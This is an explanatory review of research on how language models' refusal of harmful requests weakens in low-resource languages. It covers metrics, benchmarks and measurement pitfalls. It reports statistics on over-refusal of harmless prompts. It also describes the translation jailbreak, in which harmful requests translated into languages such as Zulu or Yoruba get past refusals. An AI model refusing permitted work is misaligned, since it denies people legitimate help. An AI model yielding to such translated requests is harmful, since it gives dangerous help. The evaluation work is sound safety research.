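# Language-Aware Refusal and Multilingual Safety Methods for Low-Resource Languages

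## Low-resource languages and how models refuse

A low-resource language has little digital text, labelled data or software tooling, however many people speak it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn chiefly from text on the web. The world has more than 7,000 languages, but about 90% of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, is in just twenty of them, according to *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026). Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help building a weapon. That safety training relies heavily on English, and models often answer requests in Swahili or Yoruba that they refuse in English.

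### Measuring a language's resources

Researchers use the label "low-resource" loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of 80,314 papers on language technology and found it or a similar term applied to 1,073 languages, some with a few hundred speakers and some with over a billion. Research on model safety commonly uses one of two more definite measures.

The older one comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much unlabelled and labelled data each had. They measured unlabelled data, meaning plain text, by the number of Wikipedia pages, and labelled data, meaning text that people have annotated for a particular task, by the number of datasets in two large research catalogues.

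| Class | Data available | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some plain text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
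| 4 | Plentiful text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Plenty of both | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The other measure is a language's share of Common Crawl. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, count a language as high-resource above 1%, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. German and Japanese are high-resource by this measure, Hindi and Thai are medium-resource, and Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba are low-resource. They use web share as a coarse proxy for the mix of languages in training data, which developers seldom publish. Common Crawl calculates the shares by automatically detecting the main language of each HTML page. Its detector recognises only 160 languages, so most of the world's languages have no measured share.

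These two measures do not always agree. Indonesian is class 3, but *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) lists it among the languages above 1% of the crawl. Korean is class 4 but medium-resource by crawl share. Cut-offs also vary. *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (2025) uses a single cut-off of 0.1% and so counts Korean as high-resource. A result for "low-resource languages" therefore means little unless the reader knows which languages the researchers tested.

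The number of speakers does not determine whether a language is low-resource either. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, compares first-language speaker numbers with the Joshi classes. Yoruba has about 47 million speakers and is in class 2, while Belarusian has about 5 million and is in class 3. Tajik has roughly eight times as many speakers as Bashkir, but both are in class 1. Tamil, with 86.7 million speakers, makes up less than 0.1% of the crawl, while Italian, with 66.8 million, is high-resource. Massoud and Ahmadi built an index of resources for 8,168 languages, scored from 0 to 100, and found only a moderate rank correlation with population (0.456). Some of the mismatch comes from institutional support, which has helped Basque and Welsh considerably. Some comes from how data is labeled. Malay scores only 24 on the index, largely because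 researchers record data from the wider Malay-speaking world under the code for Indonesian.

The Joshi classes also predate the current generation of models. Zamir and colleagues prefer tiers based on the number of words in a large cleaned web corpus. Their low-resource tier covers languages with 5 million to 2 billion words, and an "extreme-low" tier sits below it. The older classes still put languages in roughly the right order. When Massoud and Ahmadi compared pairs of languages from different classes, the one in the higher class scored higher on their index 96.2% of the time. But the classes explained only 61% of the variation in scores, and scores within class 0 alone ranged from 0 to 60.

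### How a model comes to refuse

A model learns to refuse in stages. In pre-training, it processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal parameters to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). This stage gives the model its knowledge of languages and of the world, including harmful knowledge. The resulting model can continue text plausibly, but it has not yet been trained to refuse harmful questions, so it may well answer one about making poison.

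The next step is fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the model on example requests paired with the replies they want. Some pairs match a harmful request with a refusal, and others match a harmless request with a helpful answer. The harmless examples matter as much, because a model trained only on refusals would learn to refuse harmless requests too.

The next stage is preference training, in which the model produces several replies to the same request and people, or another model, choose the best one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict those choices, and the language model then learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to a rejected one. The chosen reply is normally a refusal if the request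 is harmful and a useful answer if it is harmless.

How developers train a model at these stages affects how robust its refusal is. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse, using three methods: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies the safety decision, and a form of preference training. The method changed how the models computed refusal internally. No method spread refusal beyond a few fragile components, preserved general ability, and kept refusal correctable by small edits all at the same time. Pre-training also matters. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) varied only the last 500 million tokens of pre-training, using either ordinary web text or safety text, and kept the later stages identical. The safety text gave some protection against the loss of refusal during preference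 training.

Each of these stages needs data, and most safety data is in English. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, explain why this data is hard to collect in other languages. Recruiting native speakers for this unpleasant work is slow and costly. Human testers who probe models for failures rarely cover low-resource languages at scale. Machine translation can translate English prompts, but it does not add references to local extremist groups or local slurs. Aligned language models often refuse to translate or invent harmful prompts.

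Protection in most languages therefore depends on cross-lingual transfer, the carry-over of behaviour learned in some languages to languages absent from the training data. Transfer is possible because a model can learn to represent the same request similarly in different languages, so that a refusal learned in English also applies in Swahili. However, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safety learned in English does not transfer reliably. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports better transfer between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish, but this helps little when a language's relatives also have little data. Neuwinger and colleagues add that the benefit of transfer shrinks in extremely low-resource languages, and even more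 for culture-specific harms, because these require local knowledge that English training does not supply.

### Rates and scores

The harmful refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. The harmless refusal rate, also called over-refusal, is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Refusal selectivity, the measure that Aziz and colleagues use to compare methods, is the harmful refusal rate minus the harmless refusal rate. The refusal gap is how much the harmful refusal rate falls from English, or from high-resource languages as a group, to another language.

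An invented example shows how these relate to the scores used for classifiers. Suppose a system scores each request's harmfulness from 0 to 1 and refuses any that score above a threshold. The table shows the outcomes for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in one language at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
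| 0.5 | 60 | 15 | 45 points | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 80 | 20 | 60 points | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 70 | 25 points | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the harmful refusal rate is 60%, the harmless refusal rate is 15%, and selectivity is 60 − 15 = 45 percentage points. If the same system refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests in English, the refusal gap is 30 points.

Precision is the share of refused requests that really were harmful. The system refused 75 requests and 60 of them were harmful, so precision is 60/75 = 0.80. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the system caught, 60/100 = 0.60, which in this set-up is simply the harmful refusal rate under another name. F1 combines the two:

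F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / 1.40 ≈ 0.69.

Each of these numbers can mislead on its own. A system that refused all 200 requests would have a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, close to the 0.69 in the top row, but its selectivity would be zero. The 0.1 threshold has a higher F1 than the 0.5 threshold but a lower selectivity. Selectivity doesn't distinguish a system that refuses 95% of harmful and 50% of harmless requests from one that refuses 50% and 5%, since both score 45 points. Precision depends on the mix of requests. With 10,000 harmless requests instead of 100, the 0.3 threshold would still catch 80 harmful requests but would refuse 2,000 harmless ones, and precision would drop to about 0.04. Real traffic is mostly harmless, so precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to precision in daily use.

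Calibration here means choosing the threshold, though statisticians often use the word for the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A threshold that suits English may suit another language badly if harmful requests in that language tend to receive lower scores. In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 20 more harmful requests but wrongly refuses 5 more harmless ones. For each language, Aziz and colleagues choose the threshold with the highest F1 on a handful of harmful and harmless examples, then keep it fixed while testing on other requests.

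*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, gives precision and recall for the classifier Llama Guard 3 on a language model's replies. Precision was 0.947 in English and 0.929 on multilingual text, while recall was 0.931 in English and 0.805 on multilingual text. The classifier's warnings were nearly as reliable outside English, but it missed about a fifth of the unsafe replies, compared with 7% in English.

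Some papers report failures instead of refusals. Ivanova gives a compliance rate, which is 100% minus the refusal rate. Neuwinger and colleagues give an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that receive an unsafe answer. The two rates can differ for the same model because a garbled or off-topic reply counts as compliance but not as a successful attack.

### Where a system can take account of language

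A developer can account for a request's language before the request reaches the model. A language rule changes how the system handles a request based on its detected language, for instance by applying a lower threshold to Yoruba than to English. The system can also translate the request into English and classify the translation, which is called translate-then-classify. Alternatively, it can pass the original wording to a guard model, a separate classifier that labels requests or replies as safe or unsafe.

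Developers can also intervene during training, by adding safety examples in more languages or changing the training objective so that what the model learns in one language transfers better to others. Another option is to edit selected parameters directly, without a full round of training.

Developers can also change a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, as it processes a request. Aziz and colleagues strengthen or suppress the harmfulness direction, which points from the activations for harmless requests towards those for harmful ones. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside developers do not have for closed commercial models.

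Last, a guard model can check the reply before the user sees it. This can add far fewer wrongful refusals than checking the request. When Meta applied Llama Guard 3 to Hindi requests, violations by the underlying model fell by 54% and wrongful refusals rose by 60%. Applying it to the replies instead cut violations by the same 54% but raised wrongful refusals by only 14%. Using both checks cut violations by 71% and raised wrongful refusals by 62%. These are relative changes, so a 60% rise could mean an increase from 5% to 8% of harmless requests.

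"Language-aware refusal" is not an established technical term and could describe any of these arrangements. Lemofouet and colleagues sort the methods in their review into data adaptation, objective optimisation and mechanistic alignment. Zamir and colleagues use "language-aware" differently, to mean building models to suit the amount of text available in a language.

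## How much refusal weakens outside English

The refusal gap for a language L is

G(L) = R(English) − R(L),

where R is the harmful refusal rate. Researchers compute both rates on the same requests, translated into L, and a negative gap means that the model refuses more often in L than in English. Many researchers instead subtract the English rate of unsafe replies from the rate in L. Garbled replies in L widen the first gap but not the second.

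The problem became widely known in 2023. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that GPT-4 would answer most harmful requests when they were translated into at least one low-resource language. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2023) found that refusal weakened similarly in languages such as Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Later researchers have reused its test prompts, which were released as MultiJail.

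### Gaps in individual models

Some recently measured gaps in refusal between English and other languages are very large. Ivanova tested Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and used a guard model to classify its replies as refusals or compliance. The gap was wider for languages in lower Joshi classes, which have less data available.

| Language | Joshi class | Compliance with harmful requests | Refusal gap |
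|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | – |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 19.8 points |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | 56.6 points |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 83.0 points |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 87.1 points |

Garbled replies account for an unknown part of these gaps.

Refusal can also weaken in languages with far more text than Tajik. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English but only 69.5% in Turkish. On the same tests, Qwen2.5-7B refused unsafe prompts about as often in all 11 other languages as in English, but it wrongly refused 6.4% of harmless prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. Outside English, both models were worse at separating unsafe prompts from harmless ones.

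Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on 75 harmful prompts in six languages. A small guard model labelled none of the English replies unsafe, but it labelled 35 of the 375 replies (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog together as unsafe. Of those 35, 24 came from "contextual" prompts, which supply background text along with the harmful request and made up a third of the set. Gaikwad left out requests for copyrighted text because they measured ability instead of safety. The model would reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones. The samples are small, and the 24% failure rate on contextual prompts in Yoruba comes from six unsafe replies out of 25. No Yoruba speaker checked those six replies.

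Neuwinger and colleagues tested leading open models in about 60 languages and found that how much refusal weakens depends heavily on the model. Olmo-32B gave unsafe answers to 1.1% of harmful prompts in Chinese and 26.8% in Belarusian, while Qwen-27B gave none in either. Olmo's rate was only 2.8% in Amharic, which is also a low-resource language, so resource level did not fully predict how the languages ranked. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was almost never unsafe in any language, but it also refused many harmless requests in all of them, so a small gap between languages can come from refusing too much in every language.

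The strongest commercial models in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark, had no measurable gap between English and the other languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the maximum of 1.00 on both the 670 English prompts and the full set of 2,680 prompts in four languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 in English to 0.53 on the full set. Since the full set includes the English prompts, its average in the other three languages was about (4 × 0.53 − 0.65) / 3 = 0.49, which is 0.16 below English. DeepSeek V3.2 and R1 scored 0.03 higher on the full set than in English. A model that scores the maximum may still fail on harder prompts or in other languages, and an average over four languages can hide a weakness in one of them.

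Refusal can also weaken when the request is in English. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested models that received a harmful English request and then opened a web page, in English or translated into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili. With translated pages, refusals fell from 49.1% to 43.2% of answers for closed commercial models, and from 21.6% to 14.1% for models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

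### Counting only failures that English avoids

A model's failure rate in Zulu combines requests that it would answer in any language with requests that it answers only in Zulu. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, separates these by counting a failure only where the model's English reply to the same request was safe. This gives a bypass rate:

b(L) = P(unsafe in L | safe in English).

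Migone tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. A model's safety in English was therefore a poor guide to its safety in these languages, even after excluding requests that had already produced unsafe replies in English.

The bypass rate differs from the gap in unsafe replies. Let u be the share of requests that get an unsafe reply in English, and r the share of those English failures that become safe in L. Then

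unsafe(L) − unsafe(English) = b(1 − u) − ru.

Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 40 of 100 requests in English. In Zulu, it gives unsafe replies to 15 of the 60 requests it handled safely in English, and safe replies to 4 of the other 40. Its bypass rate is 15/60 = 25%, but its overall rate of unsafe replies rises by only 11 percentage points, from 40% to 51%.

The bypass rate leaves out the 4 improvements, so it can never be negative. Random variation between replies can also make it positive. A model that gave an unsafe reply to any request with probability 0.1 in every language would have a bypass rate of 10%, even though it was no less safe outside English. Migone's percentages therefore don't measure how much more often the models fail outside English.

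Model rankings also depend on how researchers use the English replies. Nine of Migone's ten models changed rank across three conditioning schemes meant to estimate the same quantity, although the replies stayed the same. A second invented model shows how this can happen. Call the earlier model B, and suppose model A replies safely in English to 90 of the 100 requests, including all 60 that B handled safely. In Zulu, A fails on 27 of its 90 (30%) and B on 15 of its 60 (25%), so B looks safer. But 15 of A's failures are on the 30 requests that B had already failed in English, which B's rate excludes. On the 60 requests that both models handled safely in English, A fails on 12 (20%), so A looks safer.

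Migone found that bypass risk was concentrated in certain language families and that models broadly shared this pattern. Bad translation could produce a similar pattern, because if a translation system often produces repetitive or distorted text for a language, that language may appear riskier for every model that receives those translations. Translation quality varied by language in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), where translations kept the original meaning and intent 91.2% of the time in Swahili but only 74.0% in Igbo. Migone could not separate the shared ordering of languages by risk from translation failures, but the differences between models in that ordering remained significant under every control.

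The research is also connected to Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual training data for AI. Welo Data (2025) announced a study of ten models in 79 languages, with 210,000 model-prompt pairs. Its research report, *Global Security Blind Spots*, has the same main title as Migone's paper, and Welo Data (2026) named Migone as the presenter of the work at a technology conference. The 2026 notice reported the largest increases in unsafe replies in the Nilo-Saharan languages and the Niger-Congo languages, which include Yoruba and Zulu. Welo Data benefits if developers believe that the gap is large. This does not make the results wrong, but it is a reason to value replication by researchers without that interest.

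### Models that are least safe in English

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that refusal is often weaker in English than in other languages. They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, each at up to four levels of randomness in word choice, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration replied ten times to each of 315 MultiJail prompts in ten languages, and GPT-5.2 graded the resulting replies, about 1.9 million in all.

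Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Configurations of the same model behave similarly, so these 22 results are not independent. When Zhang and colleagues kept only one configuration per model, six of the 16 models were least safe in English.

The reversal was largest in Grok, whose models gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For the Grok configurations that do not reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. Removing replies that showed incomprehension changed Grok's rates by less than one percentage point, so failure to understand the prompts explains little of the difference. DeepSeek's reversal involves far fewer unsafe replies, since its failure rate across all ten languages was only about 3%, equivalent to nine or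 ten prompts out of 315. GPT models more often followed the expected pattern, with their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on XSafety, another multilingual set of harmful prompts, with 53 configurations. Again, 22 were least safe in English, but not the same 22. Eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations showed the reversal than on MultiJail. The reversal is therefore not limited to MultiJail, though the choice of prompts affects which models show it. Neuwinger and colleagues also found a Llama model that was most vulnerable in English.

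Zhang and colleagues do not know what causes the reversal. One possibility is that prompts originally written in English work best as attacks in English. They doubt this is the whole explanation, because the reversal also appeared on XSafety, whose prompts were translated differently, and varied so much between model families.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A failure rate does not show whether the model is generally unsafe, the language is difficult or a particular prompt has translated badly. Zhang and colleagues separate these using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the model takes the place of the student and the prompt takes the place of the question. The probability of a safe reply is

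P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's general ability to reply safely | 1.30 |
| δ | The change in that ability for this model in this language | −0.26 |
| β | How hard it is to reply safely to this prompt in English | 0 |
| γ | The extra difficulty of the language across prompts and models | 0.30 |
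| τ | The extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | 0.46 |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | 2.72 |

The values for θ, δ and α are averages from the study, and 0.46 is the median size of τ. The values for β and γ are invented.

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there. The probability of a safe reply in English is σ(2.72 × 1.30) = σ(3.54) ≈ 0.97. In the other language it is

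σ(2.72 × [(1.30 − 0.26) − (0 + 0.30 + 0.46)]) = σ(2.72 × 0.28) = σ(0.76) ≈ 0.68.

The probability has fallen by 29 percentage points. It would be 0.88 if τ were zero, so most of the fall in this example comes from this combination of prompt and language. A developer could check the prompt for a bad translation or add similar examples to the safety training. A low δ would instead indicate a weakness across many prompts in that language.

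The data alone do not determine how to divide the difficulty between γ and τ, because raising a language's γ by 0.1 and lowering all its τ values by 0.1 would give exactly the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose as anchors the 40 prompts that behaved most similarly across languages, and held their τ values close to zero. They also used a statistical assumption that pulls the other τ values towards zero unless the evidence for a difference is strong.

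In simulations with a realistic mixture of prompts, half of which were harder or easier in another language, 27% of the anchors chosen this way should not have been anchors. The share rose to 60% when all of the affected prompts were harder. But the number of configurations that were least safe in English stayed between 19 and 22 when Zhang and colleagues used each of the other nine languages as the reference.

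The fitted model also predicted results in languages left out of the fitting. Given one safe and one unsafe result, it rated the safe one as more likely to be safe 87.5% of the time. Simpler predictions based on past rates in each language did no better than chance. For an unfamiliar family of models, however, looking up how other models had done on the same prompt in the same language worked slightly better than the fitted model.

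### How much translation quality explains

Better translations went with slightly smaller differences between languages, but measured translation quality explained only about 1% of the variance in τ (correlation about −0.10).

A few bad translations still had large effects. The highest τ values in the study came from a prompt about hot-wiring a car, which the Bengali translation turned into a question about warming a car. The Chinese translation of another prompt changed how to drug someone's drink into how to drink it secretly. A model that answers the altered question may be behaving reasonably, but the test counts this as a failure to handle the original request. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translations and found notable problems in 11% of them. Average τ was 0.582 for translations they rated poor or unintelligible and 0.125 for those they rated good.

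The 1% figure is consistent with Migone's concern about translation. Most of the MultiJail translations were adequate, so their quality varied too little to explain much of the variation. The set includes nine languages besides English, of which Swahili and Javanese have the fewest resources. Translation could fail much more often across Migone's 78 low-resource languages.

The native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme τ values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of the 12 referred to American slurs or institutions such as the FBI, and others sounded less threatening in the target language. The largest τ values were more common for physical harms such as theft and weapons than for discrimination. They were also more common in the lowest-resource languages. After allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44% of non-anchor prompts were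 harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they test different model families. A sample with many Grok models will produce more reversals than one of GPT models. But results can differ even for a single model. Gaikwad found that Llama-3.1-8B's rate of unsafe replies rose from 0% in English to 9.3% in Yoruba. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that the same model's rate was 23 points lower in Yoruba than in English, and attributes this to poor comprehension of Yoruba. The English rate in that study must therefore have been at least 23%. Gaikwad's prompts produced no unsafe replies in English, so the rate could only stay the same or rise.

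In that study, GPT-4o mini's rate of unsafe replies rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate fell by 7 points on the same prompts.

GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless in English, including one that asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. The test counts a refusal of that request as safe, so a model that refuses too readily in Swahili can appear safer there than in English.

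Zhang and colleagues found that models were less consistent in low-resource languages, where more prompts received a safe reply on one attempt and an unsafe reply on another. A study that collects only one reply per prompt will therefore measure individual prompts less reliably in those languages. Under Migone's definition, some of this inconsistency could count as bypass.

Finally, the choice of judge can change the measured failure rate. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, GPT-4o mini's failure rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7% on the same replies. Agreement among three model judges was also lower in Javanese (0.66) than in English (0.78), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Judges can also have trouble with better-resourced languages. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber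 Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes joint government testing in ten languages, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. In those tests, model judges differed most from human experts in Japanese and Telugu.

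## Telling a refusal from a failure to understand

A model that cannot understand a harmful request in Yoruba will usually give no harmful help. A test that checks replies only for harm will then score the model as safe, even though it has not refused anything. To distinguish refusal from a failure to understand, a test needs at least four outcome categories.

| Reply | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Declines in Swahili to write a fake note and explains how to ask for leave | Refusal |
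| Writes the note | Harmful help |
| Repeats the word for "doctor" twenty times, or lists the symptoms of malaria | Incidental non-assistance |
| Asks the user, in English, to write in English instead | Language deflection |

Incidental non-assistance is a reply that gives no harmful help only because it is garbled, off-topic or incomplete. In a language deflection, the model declines because of the language rather than the harm, so the user may only need to repeat the request in English. A reply in the wrong language can still be harmful help, such as a fake note in English, or a clear refusal, though a refusal in English is less useful to a Swahili speaker.

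A reply can open cautiously without being a refusal. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the report on the joint government tests led by Singapore, found that models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions, in languages including Swahili, Malay and Telugu. Gibberish was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili than in better-resourced languages. The testers recorded whether a reply was acceptable separately from whether it was a refusal, and during the exercise they added a "not applicable" label for replies to which neither question applied.

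### Scoring safety and language separately

In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) introduced a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. They gave Grok 3 a country and a category of harm, and it wrote about 500 local scenarios per language. They chose Grok 3 partly because other models' safety mechanisms sometimes blocked sensitive scenarios. Grok 3 then wrote two harmless and two harmful prompts in English for each scenario, for a total of about 2,000 prompts per language. Google's translation service translated the prompts, and native speakers corrected the translations.

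Three native speakers of each language also rated the scenarios and labelled the prompts. They found at least 98% of scenarios plausible in every language except Wolof, where the figure was 84.8%. All three agreed on whether a prompt was safe in 98.8% of cases on average, partly because the researchers asked annotators to review their labels where agreement was low. There were also few borderline prompts, because the researchers asked Grok 3 for either "highly dangerous or illegal" requests or benign ones.

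Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then judged how well ten models replied. It scored safety and linguistic quality separately, each from 0 to 100.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language, African languages | Language, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
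| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The judge's instructions did not allow a garbled reply to count as safe handling, so a model could get a low safety score without usually giving harmful help. This may explain why GPT-OSS 20B does so much worse here than in the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, who found that it almost never gave an unsafe answer in any language. A model that produces hardly any usable text in Wolof or Twi can have a very low rate of unsafe answers and still handle harmful requests badly.

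### Counting unhelpful replies as safe

In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the treatment of such replies matters. They tested 16 models in English and six African languages. Their harmful prompts included some from an established English set, versions of these adapted to African settings, and new ones that people in Nigeria wrote. GPT-4.1 labelled each reply as refused, "jailbroken" (harmful help) or deflected, which covers both incidental non-assistance and language deflection.

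On average, harmful replies rose only from 15.8% in English to 17.2% in the African languages, while refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7% and deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. A test that counted only harmful replies would show a gap of 1.4 percentage points and miss the 15.4-point drop in refusals. Some models, including Grok-4 and Gemma-3-27B, instead refused more often in the African languages than in English.

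The problem is clearest in GPT-3.5, which gave harmful help in 39.9% of its replies in English and 38.1% in the African languages. Its deflections, however, rose from 3.8% to 44.1%, so how safe it appears depends almost entirely on how researchers treat them.

| Treatment of deflected replies | "Safe" in English | "Safe" in African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 60.1% | 61.9% |
| Leave them out | 58.5% | 31.8% |
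| Count only refusals as safe | 56.3% | 17.8% |

The top row makes GPT-3.5 look slightly safer outside English. Leaving out the deflections avoids that error, and Zhang and colleagues did this with the few replies their judge marked invalid. But it can introduce another error, because the requests a model understands may not be typical of the whole set.

Labels from native speakers show the same effect. Akinode and colleagues had three speakers of each language label replies from five models to the same 50 harmful prompts, and used the majority label. The models refused 26.8% of the prompts in Igbo and 61.6% in Swahili, and deflected 51.2% in Igbo and 9.2% in Swahili. Igbo looks safer when only harmful help is counted, because 22.0% of the Igbo replies gave it, compared with 29.2% of the Swahili replies.

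Protection that comes from poor comprehension can disappear when a model improves. On the Nigerian-written prompts in Amharic, deflections fell from about 50% with Grok-3 to 27% with the newer Grok-4.3. Refusals accounted for most of the difference, rising from 37% to 54%, but harmful help also rose, from 13% to 18%. Models also deflected less when the researchers mixed English into the African-language prompts, as bilingual speakers often do, but harmful help rose in some combinations of model and language and fell in others.

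A model can also deflect a prompt that it understands. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of harmful prompts in English, which it understands well, and some of those replies were probably vague or evasive answers rather than explicit refusals. Its 44.0% deflection rate in the African languages may therefore reflect caution as well as failure to understand.

### Harmless requests

The same confusion distorts the refusal rate on harmless prompts. TukaBench includes 100 harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. For example, one asks how to get an edge in online exams, while its harmful counterpart asks how to cheat in them. In English, most of the eight models tested refused between 41% and 52% of the harmless prompts, and GPT-5.2 refused 72%. Because these prompts were chosen to look suspicious, the rates do not measure how often the models refuse everyday requests.

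GPT-4o refused fewer of the harmless prompts in Yoruba than in English, but it was not more helpful.

| GPT-4o's replies | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 95% | 64% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 45% | 33% |
| Harmless prompts deflected | 13% | 40% |
| Harmless prompts answered | 42% | 27% |

The model's refusal selectivity, its refusal rate on harmful prompts minus its rate on harmless ones, fell from 50 percentage points (95 − 45) to 31 (64 − 33). The refusal rate on harmless prompts fell by 12 points only because the model more often failed to give any proper reply. Reporting the share of harmless prompts answered, as well as the share refused, would show this.

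### Which models fail to understand

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested comprehension by asking models to summarise the goal of each harmful request in English. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2% of requests written in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those written in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

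The researchers then used a model to sort the replies that their main judge had marked as non-harmful. For the small models, genuine refusals made up 70.1% of these replies for English requests and 27.3% for Igbo requests, while the share of unusable answers rose from 23.8% to 71.1%. Closed commercial models did better, but their share of unusable answers still rose from 5.5% to 27.8%.

The small models' rate of harmful replies also depended on whether they understood the request. Excluding copyright requests, the rate for requests they understood was similar in English (67.9%) and the lower-resource languages (71.0%). For requests they did not understand, it fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the lower-resource languages.

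No person checked the labels in this audit, and the line between a failed answer and a deliberately vague one is uncertain. In a related test, models had to answer English requests in Igbo or Swahili. The audit classed 79.2% of the small models' non-harmful replies as deflections or failures, but 62.5% when it did not count generic answers as failures.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* used two native speakers per language to score every reply separately for harm, helpfulness and comprehension. Replies from Aya 101, a Cohere model that covers 101 languages, showed comprehension of only 28% of the Yoruba prompts.

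Incomprehension can be rare. It appeared in only 2.2% of the Grok replies that Zhang and colleagues audited, though they counted any engagement with the content as understanding. Garbled replies therefore cause much more error in tests of small models than in tests of the strongest commercial ones, and the error is larger for languages with fewer resources.

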